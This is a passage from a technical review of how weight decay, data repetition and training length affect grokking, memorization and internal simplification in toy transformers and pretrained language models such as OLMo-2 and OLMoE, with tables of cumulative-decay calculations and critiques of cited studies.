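- In five-digit addition, a one-layer transformer receives two random numbers and outputs the digits of their sum. There are 10 billion possible questions, so repeats are very rare.
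- In the repeated-subsequence task, a two-layer transformer without neurons reads random symbols in which one stretch occurs twice, and has to predict the second occurrence.
- In the skip-trigram task, a one-layer transformer without neurons reads numbers from 0 to 19, exactly one of which is 10 or more, and has to output that one.

When the networks were trained on fresh examples, training and test loss coincided on all three tasks, so there was no grokking. The networks still improved suddenly. On addition, the loss fell in several steps, each matching one digit of the answer. When Nanda and colleagues restricted training to 700 examples for addition and 512 for each of the other two tasks, all three networks grokked. Limited data therefore causes the delay on these tasks but isn't necessary for sudden learning.

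Weight decay is very unlikely to have caused the first of these sudden improvements. The network began to learn one digit of the sum at around step 150 and another at around step 270. By step 270 cumulative decay was only 0.27, which would shrink an unused weight by about a quarter.

A better explanation for suddenness is that some circuits have parts that are useless on their own. To continue a repeated sequence, a network needs one attention head to record which symbol came before each position, and a second, called an induction head, to use that record to find where the current symbol occurred earlier and copy what followed. In random sequences, the first head doesn't lower the loss until the second works, and the second does little to lower it without the first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that each part improves slowly at first, then faster as the other becomes useful.

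They present only loss curves for these tasks, so the runs show how the networks learned but not whether they ended up clean.

Some repetition may help a network learn the rule, rather than only encourage memorization. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) reports experiments on multiplication modulo 67 with a budget of 600 million training examples. Models trained on a single set of examples did not learn the task. Models that also drew a quarter to half of their examples from a smaller, randomly chosen set reached significant accuracy. In similar runs with 100 million distinct examples, the best small sets held 2.5 to 10 million examples, and the model saw each of these 30 to 60 times. That is far fewer than the 40,000 passes in the standard recipe, and the experiments again measured accuracy.

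### A circuit for five-digit addition

Testing whether nearly fresh data can produce a clean solution requires examining the internals of a network trained on such data. Quirke and Barez (2023) did this for five-digit addition in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*. Their one-layer transformer trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, or 0.018%. If each question was drawn independently at random, only about 160 would have come up twice.

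The network writes its answer from left to right, so it has to know about carries before it reaches the digits that produce them. According to Quirke and Barez, it works out each middle digit from three columns at once, with one attention head for each:

1. The first head looks two columns to the right and checks whether the digits there produce a carry.
2. The second head looks one column to the right and checks whether the digits produce a carry, add up to exactly 9, or do neither.
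3. The third head adds the two digits in the current column and drops any carry.

In 54321 + 77779, the thousands digits are 4 and 7, which give 1 after dropping the carry. The hundreds digits, 3 and 7, produce a carry, so the answer's thousands digit is 2. The three heads have two, three and ten possible results, which makes 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez propose that the neurons store the right digit for each combination.

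If the network uses this algorithm, it should fail when a carry has to pass through two columns that add up to 9. In 445 + 555, for example, the thousands digit depends on a carry from the units column, but the heads attend only as far as the tens column. The network did have a high loss on such questions, while it handled shorter chains such as 45 + 55. This is good evidence that the description of the algorithm is right.

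Interventions also supported the division of labour among the heads. When Quirke and Barez replaced the third head's output with its average, the loss on questions without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Averaging either of the other heads' outputs raised it only to 0.08, as expected if those heads handle carries.

This result is less complete than those for the modular-addition networks. Quirke and Barez did not confirm the 60-entry table by experiment or work out the faster method that the network uses for the first two digits of the answer. Their analysis assigns functions to whole attention heads and includes no Gini coefficient or fraction of variance explained, so it could have missed a good deal of residue in the weights. They compare the training curves to the phases of memorization, algorithm discovery and cleanup, but the comparison is loose because the training loss was still high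 in the first phase, so the network had not memorized its answers.

The failure on long carries does not seem to be inherent to this kind of training. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 46 small models trained on data with additional difficult cases. Of these models, 29 passed 99.99% accuracy on numbers of up to 13 digits. All 29 used the same basic circuit, which was enough to produce the answers, but they differed in which heads did which job and in how many redundant parts they had. Models that learned both operations reused the addition parts for subtraction.

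Together, these dissections make it unlikely that a network must see the same few thousand examples repeatedly to learn a short, readable algorithm. They do not show whether weight decay helped make the algorithm readable, because testing that would require training the same network with and without decay.

### Simple tasks without clean solutions

A tiny network trained on a simple task with some weight decay does not always learn a clean solution. *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time. The researchers trained one family of these networks, with a small amount of weight decay, to find the position of the second-largest number.

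They fully explained a network with 10 parameters that handles two numbers, and more or less explained one with 32 parameters that handles three. They failed to explain a network with 432 parameters, which handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Five of its 16 hidden neurons had simple roles, such as tracking the largest number so far with one position left out, but most of the other 11 had dense connections that they couldn't interpret.

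The trained network's small size may be part of the problem. ARC built a network by hand that extends the pattern in those five neurons to all ten positions and reaches 99% accuracy, but it needs 22 hidden neurons. The trained network is too small to implement that algorithm in this form, so its solution has to be more tangled. The modular-addition networks have 512 neurons for a handful of frequencies. Spare capacity may therefore be another condition for clean solutions, separate from weight decay and the amount of data. ARC also has a stricter standard for explanations than most researchers do. It requires an explanation to predict the network's accuracy from the weights at least as efficiently as testing on random examples does.

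### Small datasets as a source of residue

The modular-addition results are consistent with the idea that a small dataset makes weight decay necessary but does not itself make the network clean. When some pairs are missing, the network can lower its training loss with weights that give wrong answers on those pairs, and decay then removes these weights. When the network trains on every pair or only on fresh examples, such weights do little to lower the loss, so decay has less to remove. This would explain why the networks trained on 70% and 90% of the pairs were so clean, and why He and colleagues found noise only in the run with missing pairs.

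The account explains only some of the residue. The false peaks at 2a and 2b arise with complete data, and the standard network kept some residue through a cumulative decay of 40. The account also does not explain the 432-parameter network, whose neurons are hard to read for reasons that may be unrelated to memorization.

A direct test would be to train the same network without weight decay on increasing shares of the pairs, up to all of them. If small datasets create most of the residue, the Gini coefficients should rise with the share and approach those of networks trained with decay. With λ = 1, the share should matter little, and the measurements between 30% and 90% roughly show this. If a network trained on every pair without decay were still as spread out as the dropout networks, this explanation would be wrong, and decay would have to produce sparsity by some means other than removing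 memorized answers. The runs without decay would need StableMax or higher-precision arithmetic to avoid Softmax Collapse.

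## What weight decay does in one-pass pretraining

A language model in one-pass pretraining is more like the toy networks trained on fresh examples than the standard network. Almost every passage is new, so memorizing one passage does little to lower the loss on the next. Weight decay is also weaker at each step, since λ is usually a tenth of the toy value and the learning rate is lower, but its effect adds up over a run that can take more than a million steps.

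### Cumulative decay in the two recipes

In the standard recipe, the cumulative decay of 40 divides into 1.4 during memorization, 8 during circuit formation, 4.6 during cleanup and 26 afterwards.

Han and colleagues give enough detail to repeat this calculation for language models. They trained models with the architecture of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Their shorter run covers 30 billion tokens at 2.1 million tokens per step, or about 14,300 steps. The learning rate rises to 0.0004 over the first tenth of the run and then falls to a tenth of its peak, so it averages about 0.00022. With λ = 0.1, cumulative decay is 14,300 × 0.00022 × 0.1, or about 0.31.

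The table extends this calculation to longer runs. The totals for language models are original arithmetic from published settings, not figures from the papers.

| Run | λ | Steps | Cumulative decay | Share left of a weight that gets no gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, to the end of cleanup | 1 | 14,000 | 14 | less than a millionth |
| Toy network, whole run | 1 | 40,000 | 40 | practically nothing |
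| OLMo-2-1B, 30 billion tokens | 0.1 | 14,300 | 0.31 | 73% |
| OLMo-2-1B, 30 billion tokens | 1 | 14,300 | 3.1 | 4% |
| OLMo-2-1B, 210 billion tokens | 0.1 | 100,000 | about 3.5 | 3% |
| OLMo-2-1B, 210 billion tokens | 1 | 100,000 | about 35 | practically nothing |
| OLMo-2-1B, public release | 0.1 | about 2 million | about 45 | practically nothing |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.1 | about 1.5 million | about 25 | practically nothing |

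For the rows at 210 billion tokens, we assume that the learning rate falls to zero over the last 10–20% of the run. For the public release, which Han and colleagues describe as 144 times as long as the short run, we assume the same settings as the short run. For the Olmo 3 row, we use the midpoint between the highest and lowest learning rates.

The two fully trained models get more decay than the toy network had received by the end of cleanup, so something other than the amount of decay must distinguish the two recipes for models trained on trillions of tokens. The short run at the default λ gets less than a hundredth of the toy network's decay, but that shortage does not extend to the fully trained models.

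Unlike the toy networks, the OLMo-2 models do not decay their input embeddings. In the toy networks, the embedding is one of the places where the sparse frequencies show most clearly.

### How language models lose memorized text

One-pass training removes memorized text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added questions from seven benchmarks to the training data of language models, repeating each question between 4 and 144 times. They then compared the models' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on similar questions left out of the training data.

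Training lengths here are multiples of the length the Chinchilla rule recommends, about 20 tokens per parameter. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 repetitions raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when training lasted 2 Chinchilla lengths, but gave no detectable advantage when it lasted 15. Even 144 repetitions had no lasting effect if the model then trained on clean text for another 5 Chinchilla lengths.

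Bordt and colleagues saw the same fading in OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the same family. Training it on each planted question four times raised accuracy by 17 points on average, and another 25,000 steps of normal training removed 87% of that gain. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, 25,000 steps of decay would shrink an unused weight to 47% of its original size. Accuracy doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to weight size, but the comparison fits their general finding that models forget faster than cumulative decay predicts. Updates from new text apparently overwrite old examples before decay has removed them.

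From the published settings of large training runs, they conclude that many language models, including OLMo-7B and Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the start of training. So language models, like the toy network, lose things they once memorized. The problem for the analogy is that removing the memorized answers left the toy network with one short algorithm that solved the whole task, while in a language model updates from newer text replace the old ones.

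### Gradients that never fade

In the toy networks, the gradient fades once the circuit gives confident correct answers, which lets decay remove the memorizing weights. Pretraining has no such stage. The best of Han and colleagues' runs on 210 billion tokens ended with a validation loss of 2.609, or a geometric mean probability of about 7% for the correct next token. The model still makes many errors on every batch, so the gradients keep rebuilding weights as fast as decay shrinks them.

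Adam's rescaling also keeps the updates large. If every gradient became ten times smaller, the steps would stay the same, so step size depends on how consistently the batches push a weight in one direction. Even a weight that gets only random pushes keeps moving, by about 0.23 times the learning rate per step when Adam averages gradients over roughly ten steps, as is usual.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out where this leads. They treat training as a random walk, in which batch noise dominates the updates, and follow the weight vector of a single neuron, which has C weights. At each step, decay multiplies the squared length of the vector by about 1 − 2ηλ, and the random updates add about η²C. These effects cancel when

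length² = ηC/(2λ)

A typical weight then has size √(η/(2λ)). At the peak learning rate of the OLMo-2 runs, that is about 0.045 for λ = 0.1 and 0.014 for λ = 1. In this idealized picture, an unneeded weight keeps fluctuating at about this size instead of settling at zero, and raising λ tenfold reduces the size only by a factor of about three.

The standard toy recipe has no batch noise, because every step uses the whole training set. A weight that is not needed to fit any training pair can therefore shrink almost to zero. Adam may still keep it from getting that small, because it also enlarges small gradients if they are steady.

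Short pretraining runs may not reach the equilibrium. According to the same formula, the influence of the initial squared length shrinks in proportion to e^(−2 × cumulative decay). In the run on 30 billion tokens, 54% of it would remain at λ = 0.1, but only 0.2% at λ = 1. Comparing these two values in a short run therefore partly means comparing how far the weights have moved toward equilibrium.

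### Weights whose size does not matter

The efficiency theory assumes that larger outputs require larger weights. Normalization layers such as LayerNorm weaken that connection. If a matrix feeds directly into a normalization layer, doubling all its weights doubles the signal, but the layer then divides the signal by the signal's size, so the network computes the same function as before. Such weights are called scale-invariant.

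When weight decay shrinks scale-invariant weights, it raises their effective learning rate, which measures how quickly the direction of the weights changes. An update of length 0.01 at right angles to a weight vector of length 1 turns it by about 0.6 degrees. If decay has halved the vector's length, the same update turns it by about 1.1 degrees. Shrinking these weights cannot make the function simpler or favour an efficient circuit, because every circuit can have arbitrarily small weights without losing any output.

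In the equilibrium Kosson and colleagues describe, the average angle the weights turn per step with AdamW depends on the product ηλ and on how Adam averages its gradients. At the peak learning rate of the OLMo-2 runs, this angle is about 0.12 degrees for λ = 0.1 and 0.37 degrees for λ = 1. With a larger λ, recent updates replace the old weights faster.

Wang and Aitchison prove a stronger result for fully scale-invariant networks. Multiplying λ and Adam's small constant ε by ten, while dividing the learning rate η and the initial weights by ten, makes the weights ten times smaller throughout training but leaves the network's outputs unchanged at every step. In such a network, neither λ nor the size of the weights controls complexity by itself. Apart from the starting conditions, training depends on ηλ, which sets how far back the average of past updates reaches.

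Real transformers are only partly scale-invariant. Layers add their outputs together before the next normalization, so the relative sizes of those outputs still matter. The last matrix, which produces the scores, has no normalization after it. Kosson and colleagues had to rescale each neuron's weights to make the layers scale-invariant in their variant of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. But they found that the weights in ordinary GPT-2 also often turned at close to the predicted rate.

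The standard toy network has no normalization layers, so weight decay acts directly on the size of its scores. This fits Truong and colleagues' finding that holding the weight norm too high delayed generalization much less in a transformer with LayerNorm.

### Replacing weight decay with a learning-rate schedule

If decay mainly sets the effective learning rate, a suitable learning rate schedule should replace it. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), using a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps on web text, nearly all of it unrepeated. The gap between training loss and loss on unseen text was close to zero even without decay, so decay had hardly any overfitting to prevent.

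Decay at λ = 0.1 or 0.3 nevertheless gave a lower final training loss than no decay. The loss was higher with decay for much of the run and became lower only late in training. The researchers attribute this to the higher effective learning rate, which speeds up progress but makes the updates noisier. The noise raises the loss until the learning rate falls near the end.

For AdamW, D'Angelo and colleagues measured the effective learning rate as the learning rate η divided by the length of the weight vector. They trained a model without decay and adjusted η so that this ratio changed as it did in a model with decay. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two loss curves matched throughout training. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use because it is faster, the model without decay diverged partway through.

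They found a similar failure without a special schedule. With a longer context and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay diverged late in training, while runs with it stayed stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented the failure but slowed training. Toy networks can also need weight decay for numerical reasons, as in the Softmax Collapse that Prieto and colleagues found, but that is a different failure.

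Kosson and colleagues replaced decay more directly, by keeping the length of each neuron's weight vector fixed and setting the average angle of its updates to the equilibrium value. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained this way reached a loss of 3.18, the same as with AdamW and weight decay, against 3.21 without decay. In a longer run, the losses for the two methods were 2.93 and 2.94, and training without decay was unstable. The method resembles the toy experiments that held the weight norm fixed, and it leads to the similar conclusion that limiting the overall scale of the weights gives much of the benefit of decay.

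These experiments compare losses, so they don't show whether the models were equally clean inside. Like the dropout networks of Nanda and colleagues, a model without weight decay could match another model's loss but differ in the rank of its matrices or the structure of its circuits.

D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay "is never useful as an explicit regularizer", even in training with many passes. They trained image classifiers on datasets of different sizes for a fixed number of steps, so the number of passes over the data ranged from one to about 500. Decay lowered the test error at both extremes. They attribute the benefit in multi-pass training to batch noise, which decay and a large learning rate together sustain. This cannot explain why the standard toy recipe, which has no batch noise, fails to generalize without decay.

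Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that learn to fill in masked words in any order instead of predicting the next one. Weight decay helped little in a single pass over the data and more in long runs with many passes. It also helped keep the weights from growing too large for stable training in bfloat16.

### Choosing λ for a single pass

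Developers usually choose the λ that gives the lowest loss on unseen text, and the best value depends on how long training runs. Wang and Aitchison measured how far back AdamW's average of past updates reaches, as a fraction of the dataset, and found that the best fraction changes little with dataset size. A dataset twice as large takes twice as many steps to read, so the average should reach back over twice as many steps, and λ should be half as large.

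They tested this rule on image classifiers and on a 124-million-parameter language model trained on a quarter, half or all of a text collection. The best λ fell as the dataset grew. The language-model experiment used about four passes, so it is not direct evidence about one-pass training, and it used only one random seed per setting. In a separate test, wider models needed a larger λ when the learning rate was lowered in proportion to width, which again kept ηλ roughly constant.

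For a fixed number of passes, this rule amounts to keeping cumulative decay constant. Han and colleagues trained models with the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 designs at different values of λ, which allows a rough check in true one-pass training. The last column is again this report's own calculation.

| Model | Training tokens | λ with the lowest validation loss | Cumulative decay at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|
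| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 10 billion | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 0.1 | about 3.5 |

The best λ for the OLMo-2 model fell by a factor of six when the data grew by a factor of seven, close to the rule's prediction. The agreement is loose, because Han and colleagues tried only four values of λ in the longer run, and the two runs used different learning-rate schedules. They tried only three values for the 4-billion-parameter model. Across all five cases, the best cumulative decay varies, but stays between 0.65 and 3.5.

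That is well below the 14 that the toy network accumulates by the end of cleanup, so tuning λ for validation loss in one pass does not produce the heavy total decay of the toy recipe. The fully trained models have much larger totals because developers keep λ near 0.1 even when they train on trillions of tokens. Han and colleagues report that Bergsma and colleagues (2025) recommend lowering λ as the number of tokens per parameter grows.

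### What stronger decay changes inside the models

Han and colleagues also examined their models' internals, which makes their experiments the closest pretraining counterpart to the toy comparisons. Within each group of models, they varied only λ. They trained most groups on 20 tokens per parameter and one OLMo-2 group on 140, with a single pass over the data for each model.

With the longer training, stronger decay clearly made the models worse at predicting text. Validation loss was 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at λ = 0.3 and 2.706 at λ = 1. Average accuracy on five standard language benchmarks fell from 61% at λ = 0.1 to 56% at λ = 1. The toy network has no comparable loss of accuracy, because the rule is enough to answer all its training questions. A language model also has to store many facts and rare patterns that no short rule covers, which may be part of the reason strong decay lowers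 its accuracy.

Han and colleagues then measured the rank of the attention matrices. Each attention head has a query-key product, which determines how strongly one position in the text attends to another, and a value-projection product, which determines what information passes between them. Both are products of two trained matrices, so decay should lower their rank, according to the nuclear-norm argument of Kobayashi and colleagues. Han and colleagues measured rank as the fraction of singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of their sum.

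At λ = 0.1, both products stayed close to full rank. Raising λ to 1 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but hardly changed that of the value-projection product. In the Llama-2 models, the value-projection rank stayed almost constant up to λ = 1, then collapsed at higher values, where performance also dropped significantly. So stronger weight decay does lower rank, as the theory predicts, but the loss gradient apparently maintains the directions the model needs to pass information along.

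Short training alone does not explain the near-full rank at the default λ. Han and colleagues found that the attention matrices of the publicly released OLMo-2-1B were also nearly full rank, and that longer training did not lower the rank. By the estimate above, that model's cumulative decay is about 45, more than the toy network's 40. This is the strongest evidence that large cumulative decay does not compress a language model the way it compresses a toy network. The models trained on 210 billion tokens had somewhat lower ranks at λ = 0.1, which the researchers tentatively attribute to those models' different learning-rate schedule.

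Even the reduced ranks are much higher than in the toy network, whose output map uses about ten of 113 possible directions. The query-key product of an attention head in OLMo-2-1B can use at most 128 directions, so half the rank still means around 60 in each of 256 heads. A lower rank is also not evidence of a readable algorithm, because it only limits how many directions a matrix uses and doesn't show what they represent or how the model combines them.

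Stronger decay also made some information easier to extract. Han and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to identify the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. In all five groups of models, the probes were generally more accurate at every layer when λ was higher. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not how the model computed it or whether the model uses it. A probe could perfectly identify the sum a + b from a toy network's activity even if the network still contained a large memorizing component.

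The gap between validation loss and the finished model's loss on its own training data is the measurement most relevant to memorization. In the OLMo-2 models trained on 30 billion tokens, it narrowed steadily as λ rose. A single pass evidently leaves some trace of individual training texts, and decay reduces it, though the gap can be small, as it was in the experiments of D'Angelo and colleagues. This resembles the toy experiment in which Wang and colleagues used stronger decay to remove randomly labelled examples. But the gap measures only what helps more on training text than on new text, so a messy circuit that works equally well on both would not widen it.

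Han and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well the models learned new tasks during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset. Among the values they tried, the best pretraining λ for six sets of reasoning tasks was 1 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for those pretrained on 140. In the longer run, λ = 0.3 was best even though it gave a slightly higher pretraining loss than the default. Because only λ differed within each group, the experiments support a causal effect of decay on later learning. The researchers caution that the changes in rank, probe accuracy and overfitting are only correlated with that effect. They did not reverse-engineer any circuits in these models, so it remains untested whether the models with stronger decay are also easier to explain.

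## Late generalization and compression in pretraining checkpoints

Researchers can use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, to check whether the model memorized first and simplified later, as the toy networks did. The finished model alone doesn't show this. The developers of some open models publish checkpoints, and researchers have found both late improvement and falling complexity in them. However, none of the studies below varied weight decay to see whether it was the cause.

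### Memorized text and benchmark scores in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim to have found grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained for roughly one pass over its data. Each layer of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that activates only some of them for each input. The researchers compared ten checkpoints, spaced about 120,000 training steps apart, on mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry. They took 10,000 passages from the training data for each domain.

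They counted a passage as memorized from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold separately for each domain, so that 20–25% of the passages qualified before the last checkpoint. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on standard benchmarks, after removing the 10% of test questions that the model was most likely to have seen in training.

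The model memorized different passages at different times, and its benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after it had memorized many of them. It memorized many more passages before its scores rose in mathematics and code than before they rose in commonsense and chemistry.

Li, Fan and Zhou then grouped passages by when the model memorized them, and test questions by when its answers became reliably correct. They paired the groups by similarity of meaning. In the four mathematics pairs they plot, accuracy rose after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorized later. They conclude that grokking occurs in pretraining but is "local and asynchronous", unlike the single late jump in a toy network's test accuracy.

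### Whether the lag is grokking

"Memorized" is a much weaker standard here than in the toy experiments. In their checks on the chemistry text, Li, Fan and Zhou used loss thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0, which correspond to a geometric mean probability of 14% to 22% for the correct next token. The toy network's training loss, by comparison, was below one millionth.

A passage can count as memorized before the model has trained on it. Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge this and note that earlier work might have called it generalization, which seems the better name because the model is predicting text it has not been trained on. A useful control would apply the same criterion to similar passages left out of training. If their loss levelled off at the same checkpoints, memorization would have little to do with the lag. The researchers did measure loss on separate validation text, but it came from other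 sources, and they used it only to see how well it tracked test accuracy.

The toy network is also trained and tested on the same kind of question, whereas OLMoE is trained to predict text and tested on solving problems. A small improvement in prediction can greatly improve problem solving. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, and the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 90% to 94.5%. The loss per step falls by only 0.049, so it would still count as stable under the researchers' criterion, but the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 35% to 57%.

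Most importantly, OLMoE trains on new text throughout and may learn from it what the benchmarks require. A toy network keeps training on the same pairs after it has fitted them, so any later improvement must come from a change in how it uses them.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) shows how new data can produce generalization after memorization. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for 20 epochs on invented facts, with a meaningless symbol in place of relations such as "mother". The model then answered ordinary questions about the facts with 36% accuracy. One more epoch on 50 of the facts per relation, now in ordinary wording, raised this to 76%. In a related test, final accuracy on new wordings was 35% when the model had memorized for three epochs and 98% when it had memorized for twenty. The model built on its memorized facts, whereas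 cleanup in the toy network removed the memorized answers.

Part of the pattern also follows from how Li, Fan and Zhou formed their groups. They grouped questions by when the answers became reliably correct, so accuracy in each group had to rise around that time. They also concentrated on passages memorized early, because these left more later checkpoints to study. If a group stabilizes at the second of ten checkpoints, there are eight checkpoints after it and only one before, so even a random pairing would usually show a positive delay. This doesn't explain why delays were longer for passages memorized later, but that finding is based on the four pairs shown.

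Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is largely confined to small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as datasets grow. They write that researchers have induced it on other kinds of data by greatly enlarging the initial weights, as Zhu and colleagues did with film reviews. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) cites a counterexample, grokking in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs. According to Li, Fan and Zhou, however, the earlier work on image classifiers also used many epochs.

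Jeffares and van der Schaar's discussion of grokking describes a broader effect that fits the OLMoE result, though it doesn't cover that study. Robustness and performance on unfamiliar kinds of data can keep improving after ordinary validation performance has stopped improving. OLMoE's benchmark scores are plausibly an example. They show that useful learning can continue while the loss is flat, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model grokked in the sense of the toy experiments.

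### What the expert routes measure

Li, Fan and Zhou also looked for changes inside the model that might explain the lag. For each passage, they ranked the experts in each layer by the weight the router gave them, and kept the top ones until these accounted for 70% of the total weight. The selected experts, listed layer by layer, form the passage's route. The distance between two routes is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other.

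A second measure, consistency, describes a single passage's route through the layers. The router has a list of weights for each expert, which the researchers treat as that expert's position in space. In each layer, they average these positions, giving more weight to the experts the passage uses most, and then compare the direction of the average between neighbouring layers. Higher consistency is supposed to mean a smoother route, but the formula as printed gives smoother routes lower values. The researchers nevertheless treat higher values as better when they report correlations.

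Early in training, most passages took nearly the same route. The routes diverged as the model learned individual passages, then became more alike again within each group after its loss had levelled off. The convergence was strongest in the early layers, while in the last layer the routes moved further apart. Consistency kept improving too. Both measures tracked benchmark accuracy much better than training loss did:

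| Domain | Correlation of accuracy with route distance | With route consistency | With training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 |
| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Organic chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers used only checkpoints from the period when accuracy was already rising. Most of the rank correlations they report for the two route measures have an absolute value of 0.9487 or 0.9747, which are the values that four and five checkpoints, respectively, would give if they were in perfect order except for one tied pair. With so few checkpoints, almost anything that changes steadily during training, including the number of steps, would correlate strongly with accuracy.

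The changes in the routes themselves have better support. They appeared at every weight cutoff from 50% to 80%. Distances between mathematics and code passages did not decline steadily, so the routes were not just converging for all text. How evenly the router spread its weight explained only about 6% of the variation in distance, so the changes are unlikely to come mainly from routers becoming more decisive, which would shorten the lists and reduce the distances. Li, Fan and Zhou saw the same trends in a second mixture-of-experts model, with 55 million parameters.

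More regular routes don't show that the model removed memorized weights. A route records only which experts process a passage, and two passages can share an expert that has memorized both. The researchers describe the change as "smarter memorization", in which the model encodes the same training data more efficiently. They also tracked the size of the weights, but report only how quickly and steadily it changed, not whether it fell. The evidence for cleanup in toy networks was stronger because Nanda and colleagues could remove the key frequencies and measure what the rest of the network still did.

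Their theoretical argument, which links simpler routing to better generalization in a one-layer model, has a similar gap. It assumes that the router is fixed and that the experts stay close to their initial weights, but OLMoE's router changes during training, and the theory would need to explain those changes.

### Memorization until capacity is full

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word "grokking", but for a change that comes with more data. It measures memorization in bits, by how much a model helps compress its training text. If encoding a passage takes 200 bits with a strong reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 50 bits. The comparison is meant to exclude anything a good model could predict without having seen the passage.

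"How much do language models memorize?" measures how much a model can store by training small transformers on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. The amount memorized rose with dataset size, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

They then trained models on different amounts of real text. Memorization rose with dataset size until the models reached capacity, then fell as the datasets grew further. Loss on unseen text was highest when the information in the dataset roughly matched the model's capacity, and it fell quickly with larger datasets. This may be because a model with no room left for individual passages has to store what they have in common.

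In Morris and colleagues' experiments, memorization falls from one model to the next as the dataset grows, not over the course of one run. The random-sequence models trained for a million steps in batches of 2,048 sequences. A model with 6.9 million parameters reaches its memorization capacity at about 36,000 sequences, so each sequence would have been repeated about 57,000 times, more often than the number pairs in a standard toy network's training. Morris and colleagues did not test whether weight decay changes the result.

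The capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter helps explain why a language model can't first memorize its whole training set and then replace the memorized answers with rules, as the toy network does. If the estimate holds for larger models, a model with 7 billion parameters can store about 25 billion bits, or about 0.004 bits for each of the 5.93 trillion tokens that Olmo 3 trained on. A model of this size can still memorize some passages word for word.

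The toy network has more than enough capacity to memorize its training data. Memorizing the answers to 3,830 questions with 113 possible answers takes about 26,000 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same kind of measurement to small networks that grok, and finds a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. Even at that lower figure, the standard network's more than 200,000 weights could hold about six times as many bits as memorizing the answers takes. A lack of capacity therefore cannot explain why the toy network stops memorizing. The circuit efficiency theory does not require a lack of capacity, because weight decay penalizes large weights even when the network has capacity to spare.

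### Simplification without repeated data or weight decay

Networks can become simpler during training even when they have no repeated examples to memorize. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tracks the local learning coefficient, a complexity measure that reflects how tightly the loss constrains the weights. If a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², moving either weight away from 0 raises the loss, and the coefficient is 1. If the loss is x², y can change freely and the coefficient is 0.5. For real networks, the paper estimates the coefficient by sampling nearby weights and measuring how much the loss rises.

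Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters for one epoch on 5 billion tokens. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common short phrases, and later formed a pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. Its complexity mostly rose, but fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the first part of that pair was forming. Hoogland and colleagues don't know what became simpler, but suggest that the change may involve interactions between heads.

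Weight decay probably contributed little directly to that fall. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ of 0.05, it would shrink a weight with no gradient by only about a tenth over those 2,000 steps. Decay might still have influenced training indirectly, and a run without it would help settle whether it did.

Their other experiment used no weight decay or dropout. They trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from a few examples in its input, with new data at each of 500,000 steps. The model's complexity fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Over the same period, many of the weights in the final normalization layer shrank to nearly zero, and the model's output came to depend on only a handful of directions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports a similar late fall in complexity in related models, possibly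 with the same cause.

Gradient training on fresh data can push weights to zero without explicit pressure to do so. As the model simplified, it improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Hoogland and colleagues showed that complexity fell as the weights vanished, but not that one caused the other. They also did not compare the same model with and without decay, so decay might have strengthened the effect.

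### Expansion and compression in larger models

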